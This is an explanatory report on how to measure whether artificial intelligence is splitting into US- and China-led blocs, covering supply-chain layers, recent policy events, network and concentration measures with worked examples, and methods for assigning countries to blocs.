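# Measuring the fragmentation of artificial intelligence between geopolitical blocs

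## What would it mean for AI to split into blocs?

Artificial intelligence (AI) fragments when ties weaken between groups of countries that develop and use it. These ties include papers written together by researchers in different countries, computer chips sold between firms in different countries, and AI models downloaded from abroad. A bloc is a group of countries that a measurement treats as one side. AI is fragmented when blocs have fewer or weaker ties with each other than expected for their sizes. The measurement must account for size because two small blocs would share few ties even with no obstacle between them.

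Most writers on the subject mean two blocs, one around the United States and one around China. Both governments have restricted some exchanges, and each has recently launched its own diplomatic grouping for AI. It is harder to say whether AI itself is splitting, because the term covers mines, factories, laboratories, software and laws, and ties can strengthen in one of these areas while weakening in another.

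### The layers, from minerals to users

The AI ecosystem consists of the researchers, chips, data centres, models, standards, rules and users that together produce and apply AI. A layer is one part of this ecosystem, measured on its own. Some layers physically depend on others. Models depend on computing power, computing power on chips, and chips on electricity and refined minerals. Akimitsu (2026) sets out this order in *Artificial Intelligence*.

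At the bottom of the supply chain, China produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal that chipmakers need. Gallium is a trace by-product of aluminium ores, and Akimitsu attributes China's position to refining capacity rather than geology. Other countries could build that capacity if they chose to pay for it.

Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) describe how making an advanced chip depends on specialised firms in several countries. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the finest circuits, and it relies on optics and lasers from the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf. Japanese companies lead in materials and wafer-processing equipment. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the leading processors, and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix dominate memory. American firms are strongest in design.

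The most important chips for AI are accelerators, which carry out many simple calculations at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Companies install thousands of accelerators in data centres, for their own use or to rent out over the internet. The processing capacity of these chips is usually called "compute".

Developers need compute for training, the process that gives a model its abilities. Software shows the model an enormous number of examples and adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, when it makes mistakes. The first and most compute-intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. The report puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished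 model, known as "inference", also takes compute each time someone gives it a task.

Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model. Others release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. This difference matters for blocs because a company can cut off foreign customers of a private model overnight, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Capabilities also cross borders through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, even when the stronger model's weights are private.

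Users are at the end of the stack. India is OpenAI's second-largest market, with around 100 million users, according to ORF (2026), the Middle East arm of an Indian think tank. Research, technical standards and law run alongside the stack because they affect every part of it.

Authors divide AI into different layers, and the choice can bias the result. Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip company Nvidia, counts five: power, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya adds a sixth for data and control software, according to Huxiu's *中美AI产业未来的三种推演* (2026), a Chinese essay on possible futures for the American and Chinese AI industries. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the shorter list common in Washington of semiconductors, leading models and cloud infrastructure. In Rhodium's view, that list favours the United States because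 it leaves out the areas where China is likely to do well.

### From 2018 to 2026

In the mid-2010s, American and Chinese AI researchers published openly and built on much of the same free software. Both governments had adopted policies in favour of open-source AI before the chip controls escalated, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

The change began around 2018, when the US Congress passed an export-control law with provisions for emerging technologies. That year the Justice Department also started its China Initiative, a programme of investigations and prosecutions that extended to universities and made many researchers wary of Chinese partners. The department ended the programme in 2022, though research-security rules remained. In 2019 the first Trump administration placed the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, which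 meant American firms needed a licence to supply it. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), a Chinese account, treats the listing as a symbol of a campaign that has intensified since. The Biden administration's main addition was a broad set of controls, introduced in October 2022, on the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.

Meanwhile, diplomats were trying to keep a common forum going. Summits in Britain in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 produced joint declarations. In Paris in February 2025, 62 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, regards Paris as the turning point. The American-led Pax Silica, which deals with supply chains, followed in December 2025, and China launched the rival World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29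 founding members.

Some events in 2026 pointed towards a split into blocs, and others pointed away from one. In the spring China blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, an AI firm with Chinese origins (Zhang, 2026). In May, around President Trump's visit to Beijing, Washington allowed Nvidia to export its H200 accelerator to China. On 12 June, according to ORF, the White House ordered the American developer Anthropic to limit its most capable models to Americans. In September Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule on chip sales to data centres abroad, which Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes as a significant increase in scrutiny. Three days later Trump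 and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found that the mood was warm but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

Almost everything in this chronology is a decision that a government announced. Announcements show what officials wanted, but they are weak evidence of how many chips, papers or models crossed between the countries afterwards. Much of the disagreement about a split comes from confusing officials' intentions with these flows.

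### Two systems, one, or something in between

The boldest claim is that AI is dividing into two systems. This view is popular with consultants and journalists, and some officials are trying to bring about the split. The consultancy BCG (2026) sees American and Chinese technology becoming less compatible and thinks other countries may have to choose between them. Its research compares countries on 19 variables covering six ingredients of AI supply. This is a reasonable way to measure each country's strength, but it cannot show a split, because two countries would get the same scores whether they traded constantly or not at all. ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) reports that the US State Department has warned members of Pax Silica that they cannot remain trusted partners while taking a substantive part in rival initiatives.

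Research collaboration offers better evidence for the claim because its links can be counted directly. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) concludes that the worldwide network of collaboration is polarising into two spheres of influence. Britain and Germany have integrated with the United States but not with China, while a broad group of countries has moved only towards China. However, several European countries and other advanced economies are integrating with both. Lin Jingyu, Hua Pei and Ying Guang-Guo, of South China Normal University, instead see three diverging systems, with Europe's as the third, according to ScienceBlog's *Three AI Superpowers Are Developing Incompatible Technologies That May Never Converge*.

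Investors, and commentators in China, tend to stress how much still connects China and the United States. *China, US Remain Bound in AI Race Despite Trade Tensions, Insiders Say* (Caixin Global, 2025) reports that speakers at a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2025 pointed to open-source models, shared business incentives and the movement of talent. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, calls full decoupling structurally unrealistic, noting that Nvidia moved quickly to support new models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had tuned for Chinese chips. Some of these speakers have business to lose, and CGTN's view suits a government that objects to American chip controls. A larger weakness is that they mostly argue against a complete break, when links could fall by half without one.

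A more careful position is that the layers are moving in different directions. Its clearest advocate, the economist Alicia García-Herrero, argues in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) that governments can fence off hardware supply chains, but software is too porous for a clean break. A China Daily commentary in August 2025 also described AI as "splintering unevenly", with the two countries drifting apart in frontier research and governance philosophy but converging where they need shared standards. Huxiu's essay predicts that AI will resemble today's internet, with an American zone, a separate Chinese system and a mixed area between them. These authors agree more on the unevenness than on where the divisions are, and settling that would require measuring each layer separately.

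The word "fragmentation" needs care because writers use it for several different things. ORF's account of "fragmented growth" is an example. The United States attracted $285.9 billion of the world's $344.7 billion of private AI investment in 2025, about 83 percent. This is concentration, meaning that a few countries or firms hold most of a layer, and it is weak evidence of whether money crosses between blocs. ORF also describes the European Union's binding AI law and Washington's turn towards deregulation. This is divergence, a growing difference in what blocs build, require or permit, and trade can continue despite it. Data centres in the Gulf need American chips that they could not readily replace, which is dependence. Dependence on another bloc's supplier is a link, often a strong one, so a region can be very exposed to a future split because no split has happened yet.

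### Who needs the measurements

People who fear a split worry partly about its economic effects. Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI in a Fragmenting World* that fragmentation slows the spread of AI by raising trade costs, restricting flows of technology and data, and reducing investment and collaboration across borders. GIGA expects trade barriers to leave low-income countries more dependent on the states that lead in AI. Others, such as Vashistha (2026) in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, object that most of the world has little say in how the technology is built, tested and governed. People with these concerns need to know which ties are weakening, because reviving joint research and reopening chip sales require different measures, and a general warning about "decoupling" doesn't show which is needed.

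Those who want separation on security grounds need to know whether their barriers work. The November rule requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil to stop Chinese customers from using data centres there remotely, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). A count of chips shipped to China would miss this remote use. Barriers may also have effects that their designers did not want. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* finds that China's open AI ecosystem grew as the American restrictions tightened. The timing is consistent with the idea that outside pressure pushed Chinese developers towards openness, but does not prove it, since they also had commercial reasons to release their models.

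China's government has its own interest in separation. Zhang interprets DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, as part of a push for self-sufficiency in AI, from chips to software. Beijing would want to measure how much Chinese developers still rely on foreign suppliers, and would count a decline as success.

Third countries face the more practical problem of whom to buy from. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) uses the name "N-2 problem" for the common view that every state except the United States and China must depend on one or both of them. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, argues that full independence is implausible for practically all of these states, and that their real choice is between forms of managed dependency. The terms of dependency can change quickly. India gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in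 late May 2026, and about two weeks later the White House ordered that the model be limited to Americans.

Some of these countries may even profit from the rivalry. Connector countries, which keep strong ties to more than one bloc, can pick up trade and investment that no longer flow directly, and Eichengreen and colleagues find that they could end up better off than in a world with no fragmentation. But earlier work by Aiyar and Ohnsorge, which *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) cites, found that the benefits peak at a middling level of fragmentation and then shrink as the blocs approach complete separation. Kazakhstan has joined both the American and the Chinese grouping, and it has signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data center valley". Whether it benefits from these choices depends a lot on whether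 fragmentation is below or above that peak level.

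## What exactly should be counted?

To find out whether fragmentation has passed the level at which countries such as Kazakhstan stop gaining from it, someone has to measure it. The answer depends on what they count, because fragmentation, divergence, concentration and dependence each need different data:

- Fragmentation takes a count of links between blocs, such as joint papers or chip sales, and an estimate of how many there would be if people ignored blocs.
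- Divergence takes a comparison of the blocs' products or rules over time, and no count of links at all.
- Concentration takes only the market shares of firms or countries.
- Dependence takes the share of an input that comes from another bloc and some idea of how long a replacement would take.

Each of the four can rise while another falls. Patents provide good evidence of this because they cite the earlier inventions they build on, and researchers can count those citations.

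*Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling, Innovation, and Firm Performance* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2022) uses citations to measure decoupling and dependence separately. The Chinese value is how readily Chinese patents cite American patents compared with Chinese ones, adjusted for the number of patents in each country. The American value is the equivalent for American patents. A value of 1 means no preference for domestic patents, and 0 means no citations to the other country's patents. Decoupling is 1 minus the average of the two values, and China's dependence on the United States is the Chinese value minus the American one. If the Chinese value is 0.6 and the American value is 0.2, decoupling is 0.6 and dependence is 0.4. If both values later become 0.5, decoupling falls to 0.5 and dependence falls to 0.

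Across technology as a whole, decoupling fell from 2000 onwards, while China's dependence rose until 2009 and then declined. Han and colleagues saw signs of renewed decoupling from 2018, but their data ended in 2019, too early to be sure.

Even specialists can confuse integration with dependence. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites the decoupling study as finding that integration rose and then fell. The abstract of the study's published version, *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (2024), reports a steady increase in integration. The 2022 draft reported that dependence rose and then fell.

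In Fang and colleagues' own results, which cover AI patents up to 2023, divergence and fragmentation were both low or falling, while dependence remained lopsided. China and the United States patent in broadly similar subfields, with planning, vision and hardware the largest, and they have cited each other more intensively since about 2005. But Chinese AI patents depend on American inventions more than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents depend on Chinese inventions less than other American patents do.

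The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking US-China Decoupling in AI* (2025), a guest post by two doctoral students, treats less collaboration, less dependence and more divergence as three dimensions of decoupling. The list is useful, but the patent record shows that the three need not occur together. The post also finds that China relies on the United States for basic techniques such as machine learning, while the United States relies on China's manufacturing in robotics. A dependence score that subtracts one side's reliance from the other's would hide this mutual reliance. Two blocs that relied heavily and equally on each other would score zero, the same as two that had no contact.

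### Barriers, outcomes and trends

Barrier indicators measure obstacles such as export controls, bans or incompatible rules, while outcome indicators measure what crosses between blocs. Barriers are easier to track because governments publish their rules, but they are hard to weight. In early 2025, for example, an American lawmaker proposed a bill to decouple the country's AI capabilities from China's, and the University System of Georgia put DeepSeek on its list of prohibited applications. A simple tally would count each as one barrier and would not show how many people stopped using a Chinese model.

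Barriers can also rise without having the expected effect. Han and colleagues found that American sanctions up to 2019 had not led to decoupling in the technologies they targeted. This doesn't prove that the sanctions failed, because the study measured patent citations, and anyone can still read and cite a patent after sales of the product have stopped. A fair test of a chip ban would measure chip shipments.

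Measuring fragmentation also requires separating its level from its trend. Han and colleagues' decoupling score averaged 0.93 for the United States and China, against 0.51 for the United States and the European Union. The American and Chinese systems were therefore far apart throughout, even though they were moving closer together. Taken alone, the level and the trend would lead to opposite conclusions about whether technology had split.

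Trade has recently shown the reverse pattern, with the United States and China separating quickly while the blocs around them barely have. The logistics company DHL (2026) estimates that the share of American trade, capital, information and people flows involving China has dropped 42% since 2016. DHL also reports that trade between the two countries peaked at only 3.6% of world trade in 2015 and fell to 2.0% in the first three quarters of 2025. Over the past decade, only 4–6% of global goods trade has shifted away from geopolitical rivals. An indicator for the two countries should therefore not be used to measure separation between the blocs.

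### Five measures and a worked example

Suppose researchers have assigned every country to a bloc and collected a list of links. Let E be the number of external links, which join different blocs, and I the number of internal links, which stay within one. They also need a null model, which is a calculation of how many links of each kind would exist if people chose partners without regard to bloc. Let X be the share of links it predicts would be external.

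| Measure | Formula | How to read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-bloc share (C) | E / (E + I) | 0 means that no links cross |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | C / X | 1 means that blocs make no difference; 0 means complete separation |
| E–I index | (E − I) / (E + I) | −1 means that all links are internal; 1 means that all are external |
| Modularity | (1 − C) − (1 − X) | 0 means as many internal links as expected; higher means more separation |
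| Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) | Sum of squared percentage shares | 10,000 means a single supplier |

*Are we always in strife?* (2022), a study of Australian Twitter users, attributes the E–I index to Krackhardt and Stern (1988). Modularity is the share of links that fall within groups minus the share expected by chance. The physicist Newman explains in *Modularity and community structure in networks* that the expected share matters because few links between groups are weak evidence of division unless there are fewer than chance would produce.

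The HHI comes from the study of market power. In an example from the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, a market with four firms holding 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent scores 2,600. American regulators treat markets scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to the department's *Guideline 1*.

Suppose two blocs, A and B, have 100 buyers each, and every buyer purchases one AI system. In Case 1, buyers prefer suppliers from their own bloc, but some still buy from the other. In Case 2, everyone buys from their own bloc. In Case 3, everyone buys from A.

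| | Case 1: home preference | Case 2: closed blocs | Case 3: monopoly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's buyers: from A / from B | 90 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| B's buyers: from A / from B | 40 / 60 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| Cross-bloc share | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Expected cross-bloc share | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| E–I index | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Modularity | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
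| HHI, with each bloc as one supplier | 5,450 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

With home preference, 50 of the 200 purchases cross between blocs, which is 25%. The expected share is what would cross if each bloc's total purchases and sales stayed fixed but buyers were matched with suppliers at random. A's suppliers make 130 of the 200 sales (65%) and B's make 70 (35%). The half of buyers in A would therefore buy from B 35% of the time, and the half in B would buy from A 65% of the time. The expected share is the average of the two, 50%, so the ratio of actual to expected is 0.5. The HHI is 65² + 35², or 5,450.

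The monopoly has the highest possible HHI and no fragmentation. Bloc B depends entirely on bloc A, which could cut it off, but until then everyone shares one market. The closed blocs have the lowest HHI of the three cases and are completely fragmented. If bloc B replaced all its imports from the monopolist with its own products, the HHI would halve while the blocs separated completely, so anyone using the HHI to track a split would get the direction wrong.

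The HHI also depends on whether it is calculated from the shares of firms or blocs. Suppose 20 firms of equal size made all the sales in the home-preference case, 13 of them in A and seven in B. The HHI would be only 500 for firms, against 5,450 for blocs. Akimitsu finds a similar gap among developers of leading AI models. The index by firm has stayed near 500, but the index by country rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models. Competition between firms can be healthy even when nearly all the firms are in two countries.

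### What size does to the measures

The five measures are less independent than they look. The E–I index is twice the cross-bloc share minus one, so it contains no baseline. Zero means an equal number of internal and external links, which is neutral only if the null model predicts that half of all links cross between blocs. If bloc A had 80% of both buyers and sales and buyers had no preference between blocs, A's size alone would produce a cross-bloc share of 32% and an E–I index of −0.36, which could be mistaken for separation.

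Modularity does include a baseline, but its highest possible value depends on the sizes of the blocs. When one bloc has 90% of buyers and sales, complete separation gives a modularity of only 0.18. That is lower than the 0.25 in the home-preference example, where a quarter of purchases still crossed between blocs. The usual remedy is to divide modularity by its maximum, as *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) describes. This gives the assortativity coefficient from Newman's *Mixing patterns in networks*. The coefficient equals 1 minus the observed-to-expected ratio, so the two contain the same information, but the ratio is easier to explain to a reader who isn't a statistician.

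The ratio leaves out direction. In the home-preference case, A's buyers made 10 purchases from B when the null model predicted 35, a ratio of 0.29. B's buyers made 40 purchases from A when the model predicted 65, a ratio of 0.62. Publishing both ratios would show which side is buying less than expected.

Measurement is harder still when there are more than two blocs. *Measuring Structural Political Fragmentation* (Zhang, Castro and colleagues, 2026) shows that modularity and the E–I index depend on the number of groups as well as on how strongly they are separated. If groups are equal in size and a link inside a group is nine times as likely as a link between groups, the paper's formulas give a modularity of 0.4 for both two groups and ten, while the E–I index rises from −0.8 to 0. The observed-to-expected ratio also depends on the number of groups, rising from 0.2 to 0.56.

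The number of blocs matters for AI because some authors see Europe as a third bloc. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring separation for each pair of groups, using the density of links to adjust for size, and reporting the number of groups separately. Researchers who compared the United States with China, and then each with Europe, would avoid mistaking a change in the number of blocs for a change in how separate they are.

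### Some hard cases

Two blocs that developed identical AI systems without any contact would be completely fragmented but would not have diverged. Han and colleagues' description of decoupling partly blurs this distinction. They want to measure how far countries follow different technological paths with little need for each other's work, and their example is Chinese and American COVID-19 vaccines, which used different methods. But their formula counts only citations, so two countries that separately invented the same vaccine would get the same score as two that invented different ones. The distinction matters in practice because identical systems might still work together if contact resumed, even though the blocs had paid for the research twice.

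Suppose bloc B copies bloc A's models in secret. No purchase, licence or citation records the transfer, so the measured ratio is zero. Yet knowledge is crossing between the blocs, and B would fall behind if A stopped producing models to copy. The definition of fragmentation includes unrecorded links like this one, but the data don't. Comparing the two blocs' models might reveal similarities, but independent invention could also produce them. The safest course is to report the recorded links as a minimum.

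Figures for ordinary trade can miss links too. China's direct share of American imports fell from 22% in 2017 to 9% in the first three quarters of 2025. But when DHL also counted the Chinese inputs in goods from other countries, it found no clear decline in American reliance on Chinese content, so much of the dependence seems to have continued through third countries.

The cross-bloc share may also fall because one bloc grows faster than the other. Suppose both blocs start with 100 buyers who each buy one system, and half of all purchases cross between blocs. Bloc B then grows to 300 buyers and makes three-quarters of all sales, while buyers in both blocs still ignore where a system comes from. The cross-bloc share falls from 50% to 37.5%, and B's buyers get only a quarter of their systems from A. This fall does not indicate decoupling, because the expected share also falls to 37.5%, which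 keeps the ratio at 1, and the number of cross-bloc purchases rises from 100 to 150.

Fang and colleagues divide citations to each country's patents by the number of patents available to cite there, so that China's rapid growth in patenting is not mistaken for a change in how much the two countries learn from each other. This adjustment can overcorrect. If many new Chinese patents were worthless and uncited, they would lower the citation rate for Chinese patents and make Chinese inventors look more attached to American technology. Han and colleagues, who use the same adjustment, checked for this by keeping only Chinese patents that their owners had renewed at least three times, and found a similar pattern.

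Adjusting for a bloc's size cannot show why it grew. If an export ban pushed bloc B to build its own industry, the baseline would already include some of the ban's effect.

### What a good indicator needs

A good indicator has an explicit baseline, because the choice of baseline can change the result. *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (2019) bases the expected number of links between groups on the number of people in each group, while Newman's approach uses the number of links each group has. Suppose two blocs have equal numbers of researchers, but those in A account for 90% of participation in joint papers. If 18% of collaborations cross between blocs, the headcount baseline gives a ratio of observed to expected links of 0.36, which looks like a deep split. The activity baseline gives a ratio of 1. The activity baseline is usually fairer, but it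 takes B's low activity as given, even if barriers caused it.

Bal and Bojanowski (2026), whose software package *netseg* measures segregation, observe that nearly all published tools use a random network with the same overall density of links as their baseline. They call this "a notoriously low bar to pass", and their package lets researchers supply a stricter baseline. It also guards against subtracting a baseline twice, an easy mistake with measures that already include one. Studies of co-authorship often use maximum-entropy null models, which preserve chosen features of the network and leave everything else as random as possible.

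The data must cover each bloc equally well. This is difficult even for patents, since neither the American nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI. Fang and colleagues calculate that the American office's classifier found only 37.5% of the true AI patents, and that most of those it flagged were not about AI. Their own classifier found 91.3% in tests on American patents. For Chinese patents, they checked whether those it selected cited American AI patents and used similar vocabulary. This is reasonable evidence that the selected patents concern AI. But a classifier trained on American patents may miss Chinese work that has diverged from American work, and a study of fragmentation needs to include that work.

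Both patent studies assign nationality by the office that granted the patent, so "American" AI patents include many from Samsung and Canon. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis using only patents with domestic owners in each country and again got similar results.

Patent data lag well behind events. Han and colleagues' series stops in 2019 and Fang and colleagues' in 2023, so neither can show the effects of the chip rules and diplomatic groupings of 2025 and 2026. Trade figures arrive sooner, and data on model use can arrive daily, but faster data are often less accurate. Akimitsu therefore records when each figure was retrieved and labels it as measured, derived, modelled or a proxy, so that readers can see whether a sudden change rests on an official count or a rough substitute.

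Finally, an indicator should be hard to evade. The American controls of October 2022 covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Nvidia then designed scaled-down versions, the A800 and H800, which were legal to export until new rules covered them a year later. Counting only A100 and H100 exports would have made it look as if the trade had ended. Counting total processing capacity would have included the substitutes, but not smuggled chips or chips that Chinese firms rented abroad.

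## How should countries be sorted into blocs?

All of these measures require each country to be assigned to a bloc first, and that assignment can matter more than the choice of formula. Suppose researchers have data on 100 links, such as joint papers, between four countries. The United States and Britain share 50 of them, the United States and China 10, the United States and Singapore 10, and China and Singapore 30. Few people would dispute where to put the United States, Britain and China, but Singapore could go in the American bloc, the Chinese bloc or a bloc of its own.

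| Singapore's place | Links that cross between blocs | Cross-bloc share | Expected share | Observed-to-expected ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American bloc | US–China 10, China–Singapore 30 | 40% | 40% | 1.0 |
| Chinese bloc | US–China 10, US–Singapore 10 | 20% | 64% | 0.31 |
| Third bloc | US–China 10, US–Singapore 10, China–Singapore 30 | 50% | 72% | 0.70 |

The expected shares come from a null model that keeps each country's total number of links fixed and rules out links between a country and itself. The cross-bloc share ranges from 20% to 50% for the same set of links.

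The ratio in the top row has to be 1 whoever China's partners are. China is alone in its bloc and the data leave out links within countries, so all 40 of its links must cross between blocs. The number of links between the United States and China is more informative. The null model predicts about 21 and there are 10, a ratio of 0.48, which stays the same whichever bloc Singapore is in.

### Going by what governments have signed

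The simplest method is to use formal membership. Two groupings now make this possible for AI, though they differ in purpose and legal form.

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, including minerals, energy, chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American think tank ITIF, lists the founding signatories as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. One stated purpose is to "reduce coercive dependencies", and Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (2026) says the wording heavily implies China. The declaration is non-binding. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, describes a hub-and-spoke model, in which the United States makes separate agreements with each partner.

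China's grouping, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is a treaty body based in Shanghai whose stated purposes are international cooperation and global governance of AI. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The founders also included Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and in all 10 were African and 12 Asian (TNW, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Seven more countries signed on 31 July, among them Vietnam, Iran and Georgia (Fudan University, 2026), and by mid-August there were 38 members (Stanciuc, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026). None had approved the agreement until November, when China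 did (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

The American bloc has 10, 25 or 35 members, depending on which document is used to define it. ITIF counts 25 signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration by August 2026, and 35 countries that signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. In November only ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Britain. China's official Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), calls this group an exclusive circle that politicises the supply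 chain. The ten signatories could be used to measure a narrow American bloc, which would include no EU country.

The two groupings together have about 60 members, so roughly two-thirds of the UN's 193 member states have joined neither. Kazakhstan was the only country in both as of September, according to Sun Media's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. That overlap may not last, because Washington has warned against joining rival initiatives. CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) reports that American officials drafted a letter with this warning in August, which called signing the Pax Silica Declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment".

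Because Pax Silica deals mainly with supply chains and WAICO with governance, a country could join both without contradiction, and membership in one is weak evidence of its ties in other layers. Indonesia is a founder of WAICO, but Bean notes that it is also due to be included in the second phase of an American project to modernise ports and customs under Pax Silica. Both groupings are also new, so a researcher who applies their 2026 membership lists to papers from 2015 is assuming that countries were already on the sides they later chose.

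### Turning UN votes into positions

Votes in the UN General Assembly go back to 1946 and cover nearly every country, which makes them popular with economists who study fragmentation. The usual method comes from Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017). They place every country on a single line and call its position an ideal point. For each country and resolution, their model calculates a leaning:

leaning = β × θ + random error

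Here θ (theta) is the country's ideal point in that year, and β (beta) measures how sharply the resolution divides one end of the line from the other. If countries at both ends vote alike, β is close to zero and the vote reveals little about anyone's position. Each resolution also has two thresholds, which divide leanings into yes, abstain and no. Software estimates the ideal points, betas and thresholds that best fit the recorded votes, on the assumption that a country rarely moves far in one year.

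The agenda changes from year to year, which could look like a change in countries' views. To account for this, the model uses the same beta and thresholds each time a resolution returns with the same content. Simple percentages of agreement don't correct for changes in the agenda.

The ideal-point distance between two countries is the absolute difference between their positions. Suppose the United States is at 2, China is at −1 and a third country is at 0.2, which puts it 1.8 from the United States and 1.2 from China. Dividing its distance to the United States by the sum of both distances gives a score of 0.6, where 0 would be the American position and 1 the Chinese one. The votes don't determine which rule for turning scores into blocs is right. A rule that assigns countries to the nearer power puts this one in China's bloc, while a rule that treats scores between one-third and two-thirds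 as non-aligned leaves it out of both.

The choice of votes also matters. *Measuring Geopolitical Fragmentation* (Airaudo, de Soyres and colleagues, 2025), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, tested ideal-point distances against data on trade, investment and economic policy. Measured fragmentation varied substantially with the years and categories of votes included, especially around Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The study still found robust signs of fragmentation in trade between politically distant countries and in policy interventions such as tariffs and export controls. The effects were particularly strong in strategic sectors, while the results for portfolio investment were weaker and more mixed. The method is therefore usable, but if a study of AI reports only one version of the distance, readers cannot tell how much of the result comes from that choice.

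A more basic problem with using these votes for AI is that most resolutions concern matters such as disarmament, the Middle East and development, and the United States often votes against large majorities. India, Singapore and the Gulf states have typically been nearer to China than to the United States on this scale, yet India, Singapore, Qatar and the UAE all signed the San Francisco Declaration. UN votes are better for testing whether general political alignment predicts who works with whom in AI than for identifying two AI camps.

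### Using treaties, trade or the AI data

Researchers can also sort countries by their defence treaties or their main trading partners, but these two methods often put the same country in different blocs. Japan, South Korea and Australia, for example, are American treaty allies but have long traded more with China than with any other country. Treaties are probably the better guide to which countries will follow American export controls, while trade is probably the better guide to which would lose most from a break with China.

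A fourth method derives the groups from the AI data, as some studies of co-authorship do. A community-detection algorithm tries many groupings of countries and keeps the one with the highest modularity. This can reveal groups that no treaty records.

But it's circular to use the same links to define the blocs and then to measure how separate they are. In the example of 100 links, the algorithm would put Singapore with China, which is also the grouping with the lowest cross-bloc share, 20%. That 20% wouldn't be independent evidence of a split, because the algorithm searched for a grouping with a low share. Random networks contain some tight clusters by chance, so the algorithm would probably find "blocs" even if countries chose their partners at random.

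One remedy is to define the groups using one set of data and measure separation in another. For example, researchers could detect groups in papers from 2015 to 2018, then count links between those groups in papers from 2023 to 2026. Another remedy is to run the algorithm on many randomised copies of the network and check whether the real network divides more cleanly than the copies.

The other methods can have a weaker form of the same problem. Blocs based on trade partly reflect the AI supply chain, because trade includes chips. A government may also join Pax Silica because its companies already depend on American chips. Its membership would then be a result of the ties that researchers want to explain.

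### Countries that fit badly

The European Union was only a guest at the launch of Pax Silica, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, and joined in June 2026. Germany, Greece and several other member states signed separately, but France did not. Counting the EU's signature for all 27 members would therefore add about 20 countries to the American bloc that have not signed themselves. The EU also joined only weeks after adopting a package of measures for technological sovereignty. Yurieva argues in *Who moves next in the global AI race?* that Europe is taking part in one coalition while trying to remain a separate centre of influence. Investment flows suggest that this will be difficult. Private equity and venture capital firms in the EU invested $6.8 billion in local AI companies in 2025 and $6.21 billion in American ones. These transatlantic investments count as internal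 if Europe is placed in the American bloc, but as evidence of integration between blocs if Europe is treated as a third bloc.

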